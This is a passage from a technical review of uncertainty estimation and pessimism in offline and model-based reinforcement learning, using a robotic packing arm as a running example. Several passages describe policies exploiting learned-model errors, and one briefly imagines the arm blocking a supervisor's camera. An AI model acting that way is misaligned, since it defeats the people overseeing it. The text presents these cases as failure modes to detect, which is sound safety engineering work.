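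Theorems about ensembles often assume that this problem does not arise. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, bound how far a deliberately pessimistic estimate can exceed a policy's true performance, given some probability δ that the true dynamics are missing from the ensemble. They say a small δ is easy to achieve with sufficient data coverage, but an agent in unfamiliar territory lacks that coverage. The bound is also useful only when δ is tiny. With a discount factor of 0.99, a δ of 1% and a modest mismatch of 0.1 between the true dynamics and the nearest model, the bound allows an excess of 1,960 times the largest reward. No policy can earn more than 100 times that reward in total, so the bound is uninformative at these values.

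### Can a network learn to report its own ignorance?

Another objection to evidential networks is that their training data contain outcomes but not how uncertain the networks should be about them, so the networks have to learn that uncertainty indirectly, through the loss.

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with a coin that has landed heads once and tails once. A learner that puts the chance of heads at exactly 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 on each toss. A learner that splits its belief equally between 0.3 and 0.7 has an average squared error of 0.29. The extra 0.04 is the variance of that belief, so minimising the loss makes the learner completely certain of the chance of heads after two tosses. The same holds for any convex loss and any number of tosses.

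The standard remedy is a regulariser, here an extra term in the loss that rewards spread, with a weight λ. In simulations by Bengs and colleagues, the learner was still completely certain after ten tosses when λ was very small. When λ was 0.1 or more, uncertainty fell as tosses accumulated, as it should, but its level depended heavily on λ. The level alone was therefore not enough to tell how much the learner had seen. On a scale from 0 (certainty) to 9.97 (complete ignorance), a value of 4.87 corresponded to 1,000 tosses when λ was 0.1 and 100,000 tosses when λ was 10.

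Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, report an error in the 2022 proofs, which treat the entropy of a single point as zero when it is minus infinity. The coin calculation does not depend on that entropy, and Shen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They prove that a wide class of evidential losses trains the network towards a fixed target, whose spread depends on λ and not on the amount of data. When they trained such networks on increasingly large sets of images, accuracy rose but the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant.

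The theory also applies to the kind of network in *SEVI*. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proves that, without a regulariser, the fitting loss for this kind of network has no unique solution. For example, with m fixed and α at 2, setting both ν and β to 1 gives exactly the same predictions as setting ν to 9 and β to 1.8, so both settings fit the data equally well. But the epistemic uncertainty is 1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. The choice between them therefore depends on the regulariser, and the one in *SEVI* favours the smaller ν wherever the prediction has any error. Jürgens and colleagues conclude that these estimates are meaningful only relative to each other.

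Defenders of evidential deep learning mostly accept the theoretical criticisms but argue that the method is useful in practice. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, give it a Bayesian interpretation in which its output describes uncertainty about the class probabilities, with the network's parameters treated as known. They accept that this uncertainty does not vanish even with unlimited data. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the method to people's clicks on search results, calls it a useful heuristic when combined with a regulariser and early stopping.

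Shen and colleagues propose repairing this by training several networks on random subsets of the data, then teaching a single network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The single network's uncertainty does fall as data accumulate, and the method was among the best they tested for detecting unfamiliar images. Decisions stay fast, but training takes at least as much computation as training an ensemble. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, want to go further and represent ignorance with sets of probability distributions. The models they favour did best in their own comparison, but this approach would not reveal the tube if the features did not capture it.

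An epistemic boundary can use a relative score, as long as unfamiliar actions score higher than familiar ones and somebody chooses the cut-off using data the network has not trained on. Retraining the network or changing λ can shift the whole scale, so the old cut-off may then correspond to a different level of unfamiliarity.

### From a score to a threshold

Conformal calibration sets a cut-off with a known error rate and works with any score. Suppose engineers run 99 motions that were not used in training. For each one, they take the amount by which the ensemble overestimated the clearance and divide it by the ensemble's disagreement. For 95% coverage, the cut-off is the 95th smallest of the 99 results.

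If the next motion resembles the other 99, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks in the combined list, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest calibration score. In general, with n calibration scores and a permitted miss rate of a, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up.

Suppose the threshold turns out to be 2.4. The arm can then treat the predicted clearance minus 2.4 times the disagreement as a lower limit on the true clearance. For the usual delivery, this limit is 29.5 cm. Behind the bench it is −8 cm, so the arm cannot rule out a collision. For the tube it is 24.7 cm, although the true clearance is 4 cm.

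The guarantee permits that last result because it holds on average across cases, not for each kind of case, so all the misses could involve tubes. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With any one set of 99 scores, the true coverage typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points, and 999 scores would reduce the difference to about 0.7 points. Manchingal and colleagues object that conformal prediction mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty. That is fair when every case gets the same margin. Dividing by the disagreement widens the margin where the networks disagree, but calibration cannot add information that is missing from the score.

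Optimising the policy can break the assumption that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Suppose the arm compares twenty motions that have the same true clearance and the same disagreement, with independent errors. If it picks the motion with the highest predicted clearance, it picks the largest overestimate, which is another instance of the optimiser's curse. Each motion has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, but the chosen one exceeds it 64% of the time.

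Engineers can fix this by calibrating on motions that the optimiser selected, but the fix lasts only until further training changes what it selects. Shithil and Liu set their thresholds once, using 50 successful and 50 failed runs, and kept them fixed while the task policy went on learning. Their thresholds carry no conformal guarantee, but they also depend on new cases resembling the old ones. Moving both thresholds by 20% changed success rates by less than 9%. This suggests that the exact values matter little, but it does not test whether the scores still mean the same thing after the policy has changed.

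### Testing an estimator

The most direct test of an uncertainty estimate is to add data and see whether the uncertainty falls. Shithil and Liu recorded 200 trajectories in one region where the robot tends to fail at inserting a USB plug. They trained the risk network three times each on 10%, 50% and 100% of these trajectories, and tested every version on the same 50 held-out trajectories. The reported uncertainty fell consistently as the training data grew. This is a better result than that of Shen and colleagues, who found that uncertainty stayed flat as data was added, though they tested classifiers trained with different losses.

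A useful control would be to start from the 10% and add 180 trajectories from somewhere else. Uncertainty in the failure region should then stay high. If it falls anyway, the network is probably responding to the size of the dataset rather than to what it covers.

Another test is whether the estimate helps to prevent accidents. Shithil and Liu usually trigger the recovery policy when either risk or uncertainty is high. They compared this rule with rules that use only one of the two signals, keeping the recovery policy the same. They counted unsafe events throughout training and measured success afterwards.

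| Task | Unsafe events, no recovery | Unsafe events, risk only | Unsafe events, combined | Success, risk only | Success, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the middle block of a stack (simulated) | 270 | 234 | 154 | 77% | 81% |
| Fitting a nut onto a peg (simulated) | 450 | 360 | 310 | 63% | 67% |
| Inserting a USB plug (real robot) | 56 | 32 | 15 | 66% | 83% |

Across the three tasks, the combined rule had 23.5% fewer unsafe events than risk alone and 31.1% fewer than uncertainty alone. Those percentages imply totals of 479 for the combined rule, 626 for risk alone and about 695 for uncertainty alone, against 776 with no recovery. Uncertainty was the weaker signal by itself, which makes sense because an agent can be certain that an action is dangerous, but adding it to risk still helped a lot.

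With the same thresholds, a rule that triggers on either signal intervenes in more situations than a rule that uses only one, so some of its benefit may come from intervening more often. A comparison at equal intervention rates would settle that. Shithil and Liu also did not run the robot with an ensemble supplying the uncertainty, so their result supports using epistemic uncertainty more than it supports using evidential networks in particular.

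The estimators missed more unsafe trajectories in unfamiliar conditions, which are the conditions they were meant to detect. On the USB task, the evidential network flagged 82% of unsafe trajectories in familiar conditions, but 57% after the experimenters added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. An ensemble dropped from 82% to 43%.

Hoarau offers a check for shared bias in classifiers. It groups the cases in which the members gave the same set of predictions, then compares the variance of those predictions with their average squared distance from the observed frequency. Suppose two members predict 0.6 and 0.8, a variance of 0.01. If the event happens 70% of the time, their average squared distance from 0.7 is also 0.01, and they pass. If it happens 90% of the time, the average squared distance is 0.05, and they fail. The excess of 0.04 is the square of their shared bias, the 0.2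 by which their mean prediction was too low.

The check needs many held-out cases and can only find bias that those cases contain. An ensemble would also pass if every member predicted the overall average rate for every input, even though it would show no epistemic uncertainty. The check should therefore accompany a coverage test, not replace it.

### When the search finds false confidence

All of these tests use cases that somebody collected, whereas an optimiser chooses which cases it encounters. If engineers penalise or block uncertain actions, it will choose from the actions that the estimator does not flag as uncertain.

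Suppose the arm greatly overestimates the value of 1,000 unfamiliar motions, and the estimator correctly flags 999 of them. The arm rules out the flagged motions and picks the remaining one, because it has a high predicted value and a low reported uncertainty. The estimator would still do very well on a random sample of these motions, since it is right about 99.9% of them.

A wider search is more likely to find such a motion. The driving planner in the last section scored at least 135 plans every tenth of a second. If the estimator assigned false confidence to one plan in a thousand, independently of the others, the planner would come across such a plan more than once a second on average. But the estimator makes similar errors on similar plans, so the rate could be much lower for long stretches and then much higher when the car enters a situation the estimator misjudges.

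Even a fallback policy can be exposed to this problem. The recovery policy in *SEVI* learned partly by minimising predicted risk, with no allowance for epistemic uncertainty, so training favoured steering towards states whose risk the network underestimates. Shithil and Liu limited this by also training the policy to stay close to human demonstrations of recovery.

Anyone validating an estimator should therefore also use an optimiser to find actions with high predicted value and low reported uncertainty, and then try those actions in a simulator or a supervised test. For the packing arm, such a search might well return an action that swings a box past the packer at full speed while the packer holds the tube. A test with a dummy in the packer's place would then show a clearance of 4 cm where all five networks had predicted 25 cm.

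## Checking whether a policy has moved into uncertain states

Engineers can use an uncertainty estimate that has passed these tests to check whether training is pushing the packing arm towards motions it has little evidence about. They also need to run the policy outside the learned model and compare the result with the model's forecast, because the uncertainty estimate may be wrong in exactly the states the policy has reached.

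### How to run the check

The engineers first compute a baseline from the uncertainty at each step of logs that the model did not train on, since networks tend to agree more on examples they have already fitted. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) found in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that most of the datasets they examined had a long tail of unusually uncertain steps, so a high percentile is a better baseline than the average. Suppose the arm's five networks disagree by more than 0.5 cm on only 1% of these logged steps.

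Next, the engineers save copies of the policy during training and run each copy in the learned model from the same starting states. They count the steps on which the networks disagree by more than 0.5 cm. Some increase is normal even on familiar routes, because the model takes its own predictions as input and its errors accumulate. The engineers measure how much of the increase comes from these errors by replaying logged actions through the model for the same number of steps. They use the same estimator throughout so the counts are comparable.

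Finally, they run each saved policy in a trusted simulator or a supervised trial and compare its return (the total reward over a run) with the return the model predicted.

Suppose the replayed actions exceed the 0.5 cm limit on 3% of steps. After a thousand training updates, the policy exceeds it on 4% of steps, the model predicts a return of 84, and the arm's actual return is 81. After five thousand updates, the policy exceeds it on 31% of steps, the model predicts 120, and the actual return is 52. Someone who watched only the predicted return would think the policy was improving, even though its actual return had fallen.

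| Uncertainty along the policy's path | Predicted return minus real return | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Grows | The policy is exploiting model errors where data are thin |
| Rises | Stays small | The policy has reached unfamiliar states, but the model still predicts them well |
| Stays flat | Grows | The estimator is missing the errors, or they lie in something it does not measure |
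| Stays flat | Stays small | Neither problem has appeared in the conditions tested |

The uncertainty measurements test whether the policy visits states with little data, and the returns test for overestimation. Neither would detect the arm parking a pallet in front of the supervisor's camera, because it is the supervisor who becomes more uncertain. To test for that, engineers could ask the supervisor before and after the arm acts whether anyone is in the walkway, and compare the number of correct answers.

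### Penalty sweeps on a walking robot

In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) ran much of this check on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Their model receives 32 recorded steps, at 50 steps per second, and then continues from its own predictions. An ensemble of five output networks on a shared base estimates the model's epistemic uncertainty. When they compared the predictions with recorded trajectories, the estimated uncertainty rose closely in line with the error.

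They then trained policies inside the model, in 4,096 parallel copies of the imagined robot, and subtracted a penalty for uncertainty, weighted by λ, from the reward. They tested the finished policies outside the model, on what they call real dynamics.

With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the model but did badly outside it, where the robot often collided or could not walk at all. With λ at 2 or above, the robot mostly stood still or made small, useless movements. With λ at 1, the reward in the model rose steadily, the uncertainty stayed under control and the robot also walked well outside the model.

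Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, repeated the sweep on the same type of robot, entirely in simulation. Li and colleagues had released code only for online training and no dataset, so Zymla and colleagues rebuilt the offline version and used about six million steps of their own data. Without a penalty, the policy earned more imagined reward and visited more uncertain states. As λ increased, uncertainty and imagined reward both fell, and the gap between imagined and simulated return shrank.

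These results fit the claim that optimisation leads agents into states they know little about and makes them overestimate how well they will do there. But the sweeps compare a policy that ignores uncertainty with policies penalised for it. Even a policy with no tendency to seek out uncertain states would visit more of them than one penalised for doing so. Any policy that departs from the logs, for whatever reason, is also likely to reach less familiar states.

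A better control would be a policy that has changed just as much but was not selected for its score. Engineers could make one by adding random noise to the original network until its actions differ from the logged ones as much as the optimised policy's do. If the optimised policy still visited more uncertain states than this control, optimisation would be the likely cause. Unfamiliarity alone is less likely to explain the gap in returns, because it should make forecasts too low about as often as too high.

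A small gap does not necessarily mean the policy is good, because the return of a robot that stands still is easy to forecast. The real return has to be good as well.

Zymla and colleagues also tested the trained model that Li and colleagues had released. On the new ANYmal D data, it predicted no better than always guessing the dataset's average, which gives an error of about 1 on their scale. Their own best model had an error of 0.29 over 32 steps and 0.39 over 160. They checked that a software mismatch had not caused the failure. Their study therefore reproduces the penalty's effect with a new model, not the original. It also shows that a model that is accurate on one dataset can be inaccurate on another, even for the same type of robot.

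### A planner whose forecasts held up

Optimising against a learned model can leave only a small gap between predicted and actual returns. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) built a planner that takes five candidate plans from a learned policy, improves each once using a learned model, carries out the first action of the best plan, and then plans again. They tested it on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task in which the agent swings a two-link pendulum upright. Over ten test episodes for each of three training runs, predicted and actual returns differed little, even though this version of the planner had no penalty for uncertainty.

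Spieler and Behnke suggest two reasons. The planner looks only a short way ahead, so errors have little time to accumulate, and replanning at every step corrects some of them. They acknowledge that models of other tasks may be less accurate.

The planner also searches very little. It evaluates its model 75 times per decision, while two older planners in the same comparison do so 120,000 times, so it has far fewer chances to find a plan that the model overvalues. The agent also kept collecting real experience during training, which let it correct the model in the states its policy had started to visit. The result is therefore good evidence that short plans and fresh data can keep forecasts accurate, but weak evidence about extensive search against a fixed model. Spieler and Behnke measured only returns on this task, so the result does not show whether the policy moved into less certain states.

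They did measure uncertainty on Dog Run, a harder task in which the agent controls a simulated dog. Five networks estimated the value of each state and action, and episodes in which the networks disagreed more had much lower returns. The rank correlation between disagreement and return was between −0.80 and −0.93, depending on the planner. Disagreement was less closely related to the size of the error in the value estimates, with a correlation of 0.46 to 0.68. An agent can do badly in unfamiliar states and still correctly predict that its return will be low.

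Dog Run also shows why engineers should measure the gap more than once. TD-MPC2, a method that Spieler and Behnke built on, overestimated its values early in training and underestimated them by the end. A single measurement near the crossover would have shown almost no error.

### When measurements inside the model miss the problem

A flat uncertainty curve is only weak evidence that a policy has stayed out of uncertain states. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) compares its own measure of uncertainty with seventeen older ones. When the environment changed or a predicted trajectory diverged from reality, the older measures barely changed or moved in the wrong direction. The paper's own measure, which learns from experience to estimate how unreliable each predicted state is, did respond.

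Other measurements taken inside a model can fail too. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained a policy for a battle game in which two teams of five characters fight over towers. The policy learned only from imagined games, each 1,400 time steps long, and Kieto tested it in the real game after every update. In early runs, its wins rose to about 30 in 60 games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates.

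Nothing that Kieto measured inside the model tracked this collapse. Imagined reward, imagined deaths and the randomness of the policy's choices each correlated with real wins at 0.37 or less in absolute value. Kills in the real games correlated with wins at 0.84, because the policy was learning to stop fighting. None of the measurements inside the model estimated epistemic uncertainty, so an ensemble might have given a warning. But the collapse shows that a team cannot rely on imagined reward to decide when to stop training.

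Kieto found the model's faults by comparing its errors on its training data with its errors on the policy's own games, a check that needs no uncertainty estimate. The model predicted about the right number of tower falls on the training data, but 1.79 times the true number on 100 new games played by the final policy. After Kieto retrained the model on the policy's recent games, its prediction came within 16% of the true number. Using the retrained model, with the same recipe for training the policy, raised the real win rate by 9.2 percentage points.

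*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) similarly observes that when robots practise in video models, a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits. The packing arm's engineers could check for this by recording a hundred supervised deliveries under the new policy. If the model's errors are much larger on these than on held-out logs, the policy has moved into states the model has not learned to predict, even if the ensemble's uncertainty estimate is low.

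### Failure with a perfect model

So far, the explanation for a growing gap has been errors in the learned model. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and leaving everything else the same. Performance often collapsed, when it should have improved if model errors were the only problem.

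The table gives results for three simulated robots, each with a medium-quality dataset. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance. MOBILE is a leading method that penalises model uncertainty, and RAVL is the fix that Sims and colleagues propose.

| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
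| Hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

The penalty is zero when the model has no errors, so any other method that relies on such a penalty would give the same results with the true dynamics. Sims and colleagues describe these results as complete failure on most of the tasks. That description fits five of their nine datasets, where the score fell below 20, but the score hardly changed on two of the three HalfCheetah datasets.

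The cause is the length of the practice runs. These methods start each run from a logged state and end it after a few steps to stop errors accumulating. Suppose the arm's runs last five steps, and it needs at least five steps to reach the far corner of the shelf. Whenever it gets there, the run ends. Training uses the corner's value to update the states that lead to it, but never updates the corner's own value, because the arm never acts from there. If the network gives the corner a value of 40 when the true value is 2, nothing corrects it. With γ at 0.99 and no reward on the way, a state five steps earlier gets a value of about 38, and the policy learns to head for the corner.

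Sims and colleagues call such places edge-of-reach states. In a neural network, raising the value estimates of nearby states can also raise the estimate for the corner, so the estimates can keep growing. In their experiments, the estimates grew so large that model errors could explain them only if the model had predicted rewards of around a hundred million. The predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true ones.

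Sims and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a simple two-dimensional world, again using the true dynamics. Cutting the practice runs from 30 steps to 10 was enough to cause the failure. Performance improved for the first 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to head for places it had never acted from, and after about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states and its performance collapsed. When they corrected the values of those states alone, 0.4% of all states, the problem disappeared.

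Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL) trains several value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates in each update. The networks disagree most about edge-of-reach states, so the lowest estimate for those states tends to be low. Sims and colleagues argue that penalties on model uncertainty had been solving the same problem by accident. Model uncertainty is usually higher far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be.

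Optimisation still drives the policy towards states it has no evidence about, but this finding shows that the missing evidence is about what happens after the run ends. The policy's predictions of movement may be perfect, so an ensemble that predicts movement could show no disagreement about the corner.

Engineers should repeat the drift check with an ensemble of value networks and record the rewards predicted during each run separately from the value estimate added at its end. If the predicted rewards match the real ones but the final value estimate is far too high, a more accurate model will not help. Sims and colleagues note that learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks, and that in other settings model errors and overestimated final values may occur together.

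### Longer practice runs

Later work supports the diagnosis and suggests a different remedy. When a practice run lasts H steps, the estimated value of its starting state is:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹rᴴ⁻¹ + γᴴ × (estimated value of the final state)

With γ at 0.99, an error of 100 in the final value adds 95 to the estimate from a 5-step run, 37 from a 100-step run and less than 1 from a 500-step run. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) also warns that short runs lead to many biased updates, whose errors accumulate.

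Ni and colleagues dropped the uncertainty penalty and let each practice run continue until its uncertainty exceeded a limit taken from the dataset. When they set the limit at the highest uncertainty in the dataset, runs often lasted hundreds of steps, and the average score on twelve datasets of simulated walking robots was 80.1. The score fell to 45.1 with a limit at the 99th percentile and to 22.5 with one at the 90th. The policies that failed had greatly overestimated values. So an engineer who cuts practice runs short when uncertainty rises could make the overestimation worse.

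Long runs are not enough on their own because they depend more heavily on the model. On one Hopper dataset with narrow coverage, adding a penalty for uncertainty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment. This is common in such research, but a hospital or factory with only fixed data cannot do it.

### Scoring a policy with the model that chose it

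Many published studies have no real return to compare with the predicted one. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) searched ten years of *Management Science* for papers that fit a model to data, use it to choose a policy and report how much the policy would improve results. They used a language model to narrow 875 search results to 111, then read those in full. Of the 55 papers that qualified, 53 estimated the improvement with a model, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen the policy. Only nine reported confidence intervals, and none of these allowed for the effect of optimisation.

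The most common defence in these papers was that the model is accurate. Bastani and colleagues give a counterexample, adapted here to the arm. Suppose the arm's output rises linearly from 0 at zero speed to 1 at 99% of top speed, then drops to 0 at top speed because boxes slip from the gripper. Engineers test speeds evenly across the range and fit a straight line through zero. The line has a slope of 0.995 and a mean squared error of only about 0.003. An optimiser that uses this line will choose top speed, where the predicted output is 0.995 and the actual output is 0.

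Fitting another line to new data would not expose the error, because the new line would have the same slope. Engineers can correct the optimiser's curse with held-out data only if they use the recorded outcomes themselves, rather than using the data to train another model with the same fault.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated a programme that assigns refugees to 43 US locations. They designed the simulation so that no assignment could change the expected employment rate. When they scored the chosen assignments with a type of model from earlier research on refugees, they still found apparent gains of around 60%. Two other types of model gave smaller false gains.

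An alternative, inverse probability weighting, counts only the people whom the agency happened to send where the policy would have sent them, and gives more weight to those whose placements were unlikely. It is unbiased if the original placements were random with known probabilities, but it discards most of the data. With 43 equally likely locations, it would use only about 23 of every 1,000 people.

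Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, applied this method to real refugee data. Their original model had predicted that algorithmic assignment would raise employment by 13.2 percentage points, from 33.7%. Weighting alone gave an estimate of 14.2 points, and two methods that combine weighting with a model gave 9.6 and 10.8.

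Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not produce their original result, and suggest that their models may have shrunk predictions towards the average enough to prevent it. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that scoring with a model always inflates results, and Bastani and colleagues say their simulation does not prove the real policies ineffective. But the 95% confidence interval for the 14.2-point gain runs from −0.4 to 28.8, so the true gain could be much smaller than the model predicted.

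Robot engineers are often better placed, because they can run the new policy under supervision and record what happens. But the optimiser's curse still applies if they use those real returns to choose between saved policies. One of Kieto's policies looked better than its rivals when it won 45% of the games used for tracking progress, but it won only 34% of the games set aside for the final report. The packing arm's engineers should therefore choose a policy on one set of supervised deliveries and estimate its performance on another. If they are worried about rare accidents, the second set will need to be large, because after 300 deliveries without a collision they could be 95% confident only that the collision rate is below about 1%.

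## Limiting a policy trained on fixed data or a learned model

If these checks show that the packing arm's policy is drifting into states it has little evidence about, engineers can change the training so that drifting no longer increases the policy's reward. They can subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the reward, end practice runs where the model becomes unreliable, keep the policy close to the logged behaviour, or make each update to the policy more cautious. Each method has a setting for how strict it is, and choosing that setting without risking an accident is harder than programming the method.

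### Subtracting a penalty

Suppose the arm can place a box in two ways. Method A has a predicted reward of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and method B has a predicted reward of 1.6 and an uncertainty of 0.8. An arm that maximises predicted reward chooses B. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward r with

r − λu

where u is the estimated uncertainty and λ is the weight of the penalty. A then scores 1.0 − 0.1λ and B scores 1.6 − 0.8λ. B wins until λ passes about 0.86, and A wins after that. Once λ passes 10, even A scores less than standing still, if standing still earns nothing and involves no uncertainty.

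The penalty comes from a proof about forecasts. A policy's return in the model differs from its true return only because the model sends it to the wrong next states. Each such mistake can cost at most the error in the predicted probabilities times the largest possible difference in value between states. If u is never smaller than the error in the probabilities, and λ is large enough to cover the difference in value, the penalised return cannot exceed the true return. Yu and colleagues then prove that, for every policy π:

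true return of the trained policy ≥ true return of π − 2λ × (total uncertainty π meets in the model)

The factor of 2 arises because the model may undervalue π, and the penalty then lowers π's score again. Suppose the logged routine earns 80 with a total penalty of 3, and a faster routine would earn 100 with a total penalty of 15. The trained policy is guaranteed to earn at least 74, the larger of 80 − 6 and 100 − 30. If more data cut the faster routine's penalty to 5, the guarantee would rise to 90. The data therefore need to cover only one good policy well.

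With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the proof requires λ to be 99, which is so large that an error of 1% in the probabilities cancels almost all the reward a step can earn. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) of the paper mentions that the bound is loose. In practice, Yu and colleagues tune λ. They advise raising it if u underestimates the model's error and lowering it if u greatly overestimates the error.

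Their u also combines ignorance with aleatoric uncertainty, because it is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for the next state. An arm with this penalty would avoid the packer's unpredictable reaches for tape even after training on years of recordings. Engineers who want an epistemic boundary should penalise disagreement between the networks' average predictions, as Ni and colleagues do in their tests of penalties.

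The penalty works best when the task requires going beyond the logged data. Yu and colleagues used logs of a simulated cheetah learning to run to train policies that were also rewarded for jumping. The best logged run scored 1,809 under the new reward, a policy trained without the penalty scored 2,971, and one trained with it scored 4,017. They also trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The penalty raised its score from 14 to 2,531, slightly above the best logged run.

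MOPO did badly on a dataset for Hopper, a one-legged robot, that included a million steps from a fully trained policy. Copying the logged actions scored 111.9, training in the model without a penalty scored 56.0, and MOPO scored 23.7. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) likewise reports that MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance present in the data. Ni and colleagues list a score of 81.6 for MOPO on a later release of the Hopper dataset, so the penalty may not be the main cause. But anyone using it should also train a policy that copies the logs, and be suspicious if the penalised policy does worse.

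Engineers can get a starting value for λ from held-out logs by replaying recorded actions through the model and comparing the predicted return with the recorded one. Suppose the model predicts 84 for a stretch whose recorded return was 78, and the uncertainty along that stretch adds up to 8. Then λ must be at least 6/8, or 0.75, to keep the penalised forecast from exceeding the recorded return. Repeating this for many stretches and taking a high percentile of the results gives a λ that covers most of them. This value is only a minimum, because an optimiser will favour actions with larger errors than those in the logs.

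If λ is too small, the predicted return and the uncertainty rise together during training. If it is too large, the arm idles, as the walking robot did at the highest penalties Li and colleagues tested.

### Ending the run where the model becomes unreliable

A penalty lets the arm take a few uncertain steps if they lead to high reward. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) set a stricter limit in *MOReL*. They train four models and mark a state and action as unknown if any two of the models disagree by more than a threshold. A policy that enters an unknown region during practice moves to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a large negative reward at every step.

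Suppose a shortcut has one step with an uncertainty of 0.8, followed by hundreds of familiar steps that earn high reward. With λ at 1, the penalty subtracts 0.8 from the shortcut's total reward. If 0.8 is above the threshold, HALT removes the reward from all the later steps.

HALT made training more stable. When Kidambi and colleagues trained policies in a model without it, performance on three of four simulated robots often fell after a few hundred updates. With HALT, performance rose almost steadily, and the pessimistic model never predicted a return much higher than the real one. On twelve standard datasets, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.6, according to the scores in each method's own paper. MOReL scored higher on all eight datasets for Hopper and Walker2d, which can fall over, but MOPO scored higher on all four for HalfCheetah, whose runs do not end in a fall. This pattern suggests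 that a hard stop helps most where one bad step can ruin a run, although MOReL and MOPO also differed in other ways.

A published threshold is a poor guide for a new system. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared MOReL's paper with its code and found that the code had no HALT state, used a significantly different penalty, and calculated and tuned the threshold differently.

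How training values the rest of a run after the cut-off matters as much as the threshold. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the run and counts all later reward as zero, and shows that this is equivalent to a HALT state without the negative reward. Ni and colleagues also end the run, but keep the estimated value of its last state.

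| What training counts after the cut-off | Does the policy have a reason to stay away? |
|---|---|
| A large negative reward at every step (Kidambi and colleagues) | Yes |
| Zero (*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models*) | Only if carrying on would have earned more than zero |
| The estimated value of the last state (Ni and colleagues) | No, the cut-off only keeps bad predictions out of the training data |

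Counting the value of an unknown region as zero can backfire when rewards are negative. If the arm loses 1 point for every second until it delivers a box, reaching an unknown region ends the losses, so training will teach it to go there. A large penalty for uncertainty can cause the same problem by making ordinary rewards negative. Engineers who combine this penalty with a value of zero should check that the logged behaviour still earns a positive reward at a typical step after the penalty. Keeping the estimated value avoids the incentive to enter unknown regions but leaves the policy exposed to the edge-of-reach problem.

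Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, explain the case for cut-offs with a bound on the gap between the two returns:

real return ≥ predicted return − C

C grows in proportion to

Σ γᵗ × (sum of the worst model errors from step 0 to step t), added up over every step t of the run

The worst error is the largest anywhere in the region where engineers let the policy use the model. If it is the same at every step and γ is 0.99, the sum is about 15 times that error for a 5-step run and about 2,700 times for a 100-step run. Engineers can keep C small by shortening the runs or shrinking the region. Frauenknecht and colleagues prefer to shrink the region, because short runs can make the policy short-sighted.

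Nobody knows the true error, so they use epistemic uncertainty instead, assuming the networks are flexible enough to represent the environment. They set one limit on uncertainty at each step and another on the total over the run. For the arm, the limits might be 0.5 cm of disagreement at any step and 5 cm in total. A run with 0.4 cm of disagreement at every step would stay within the first limit but end at the thirteenth step, when the total reaches 5.2 cm. Neither limit would catch the cardboard tube, because all five networks agreed about it.

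With this method, a small one-wheeled robot learned to race better than a conventional controller after 11 minutes of real driving. It collected new data between rounds of training, so the result does not directly apply to a fixed dataset.

A cut-off also helps an agent that plans while it acts. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) added a cautious planner to trained agents and tested them in altered environments. On Reacher, a simulated arm, a planner with a MOReL-style cut-off made the agent more robust, but without the cut-off the agent did worse than with no planner.

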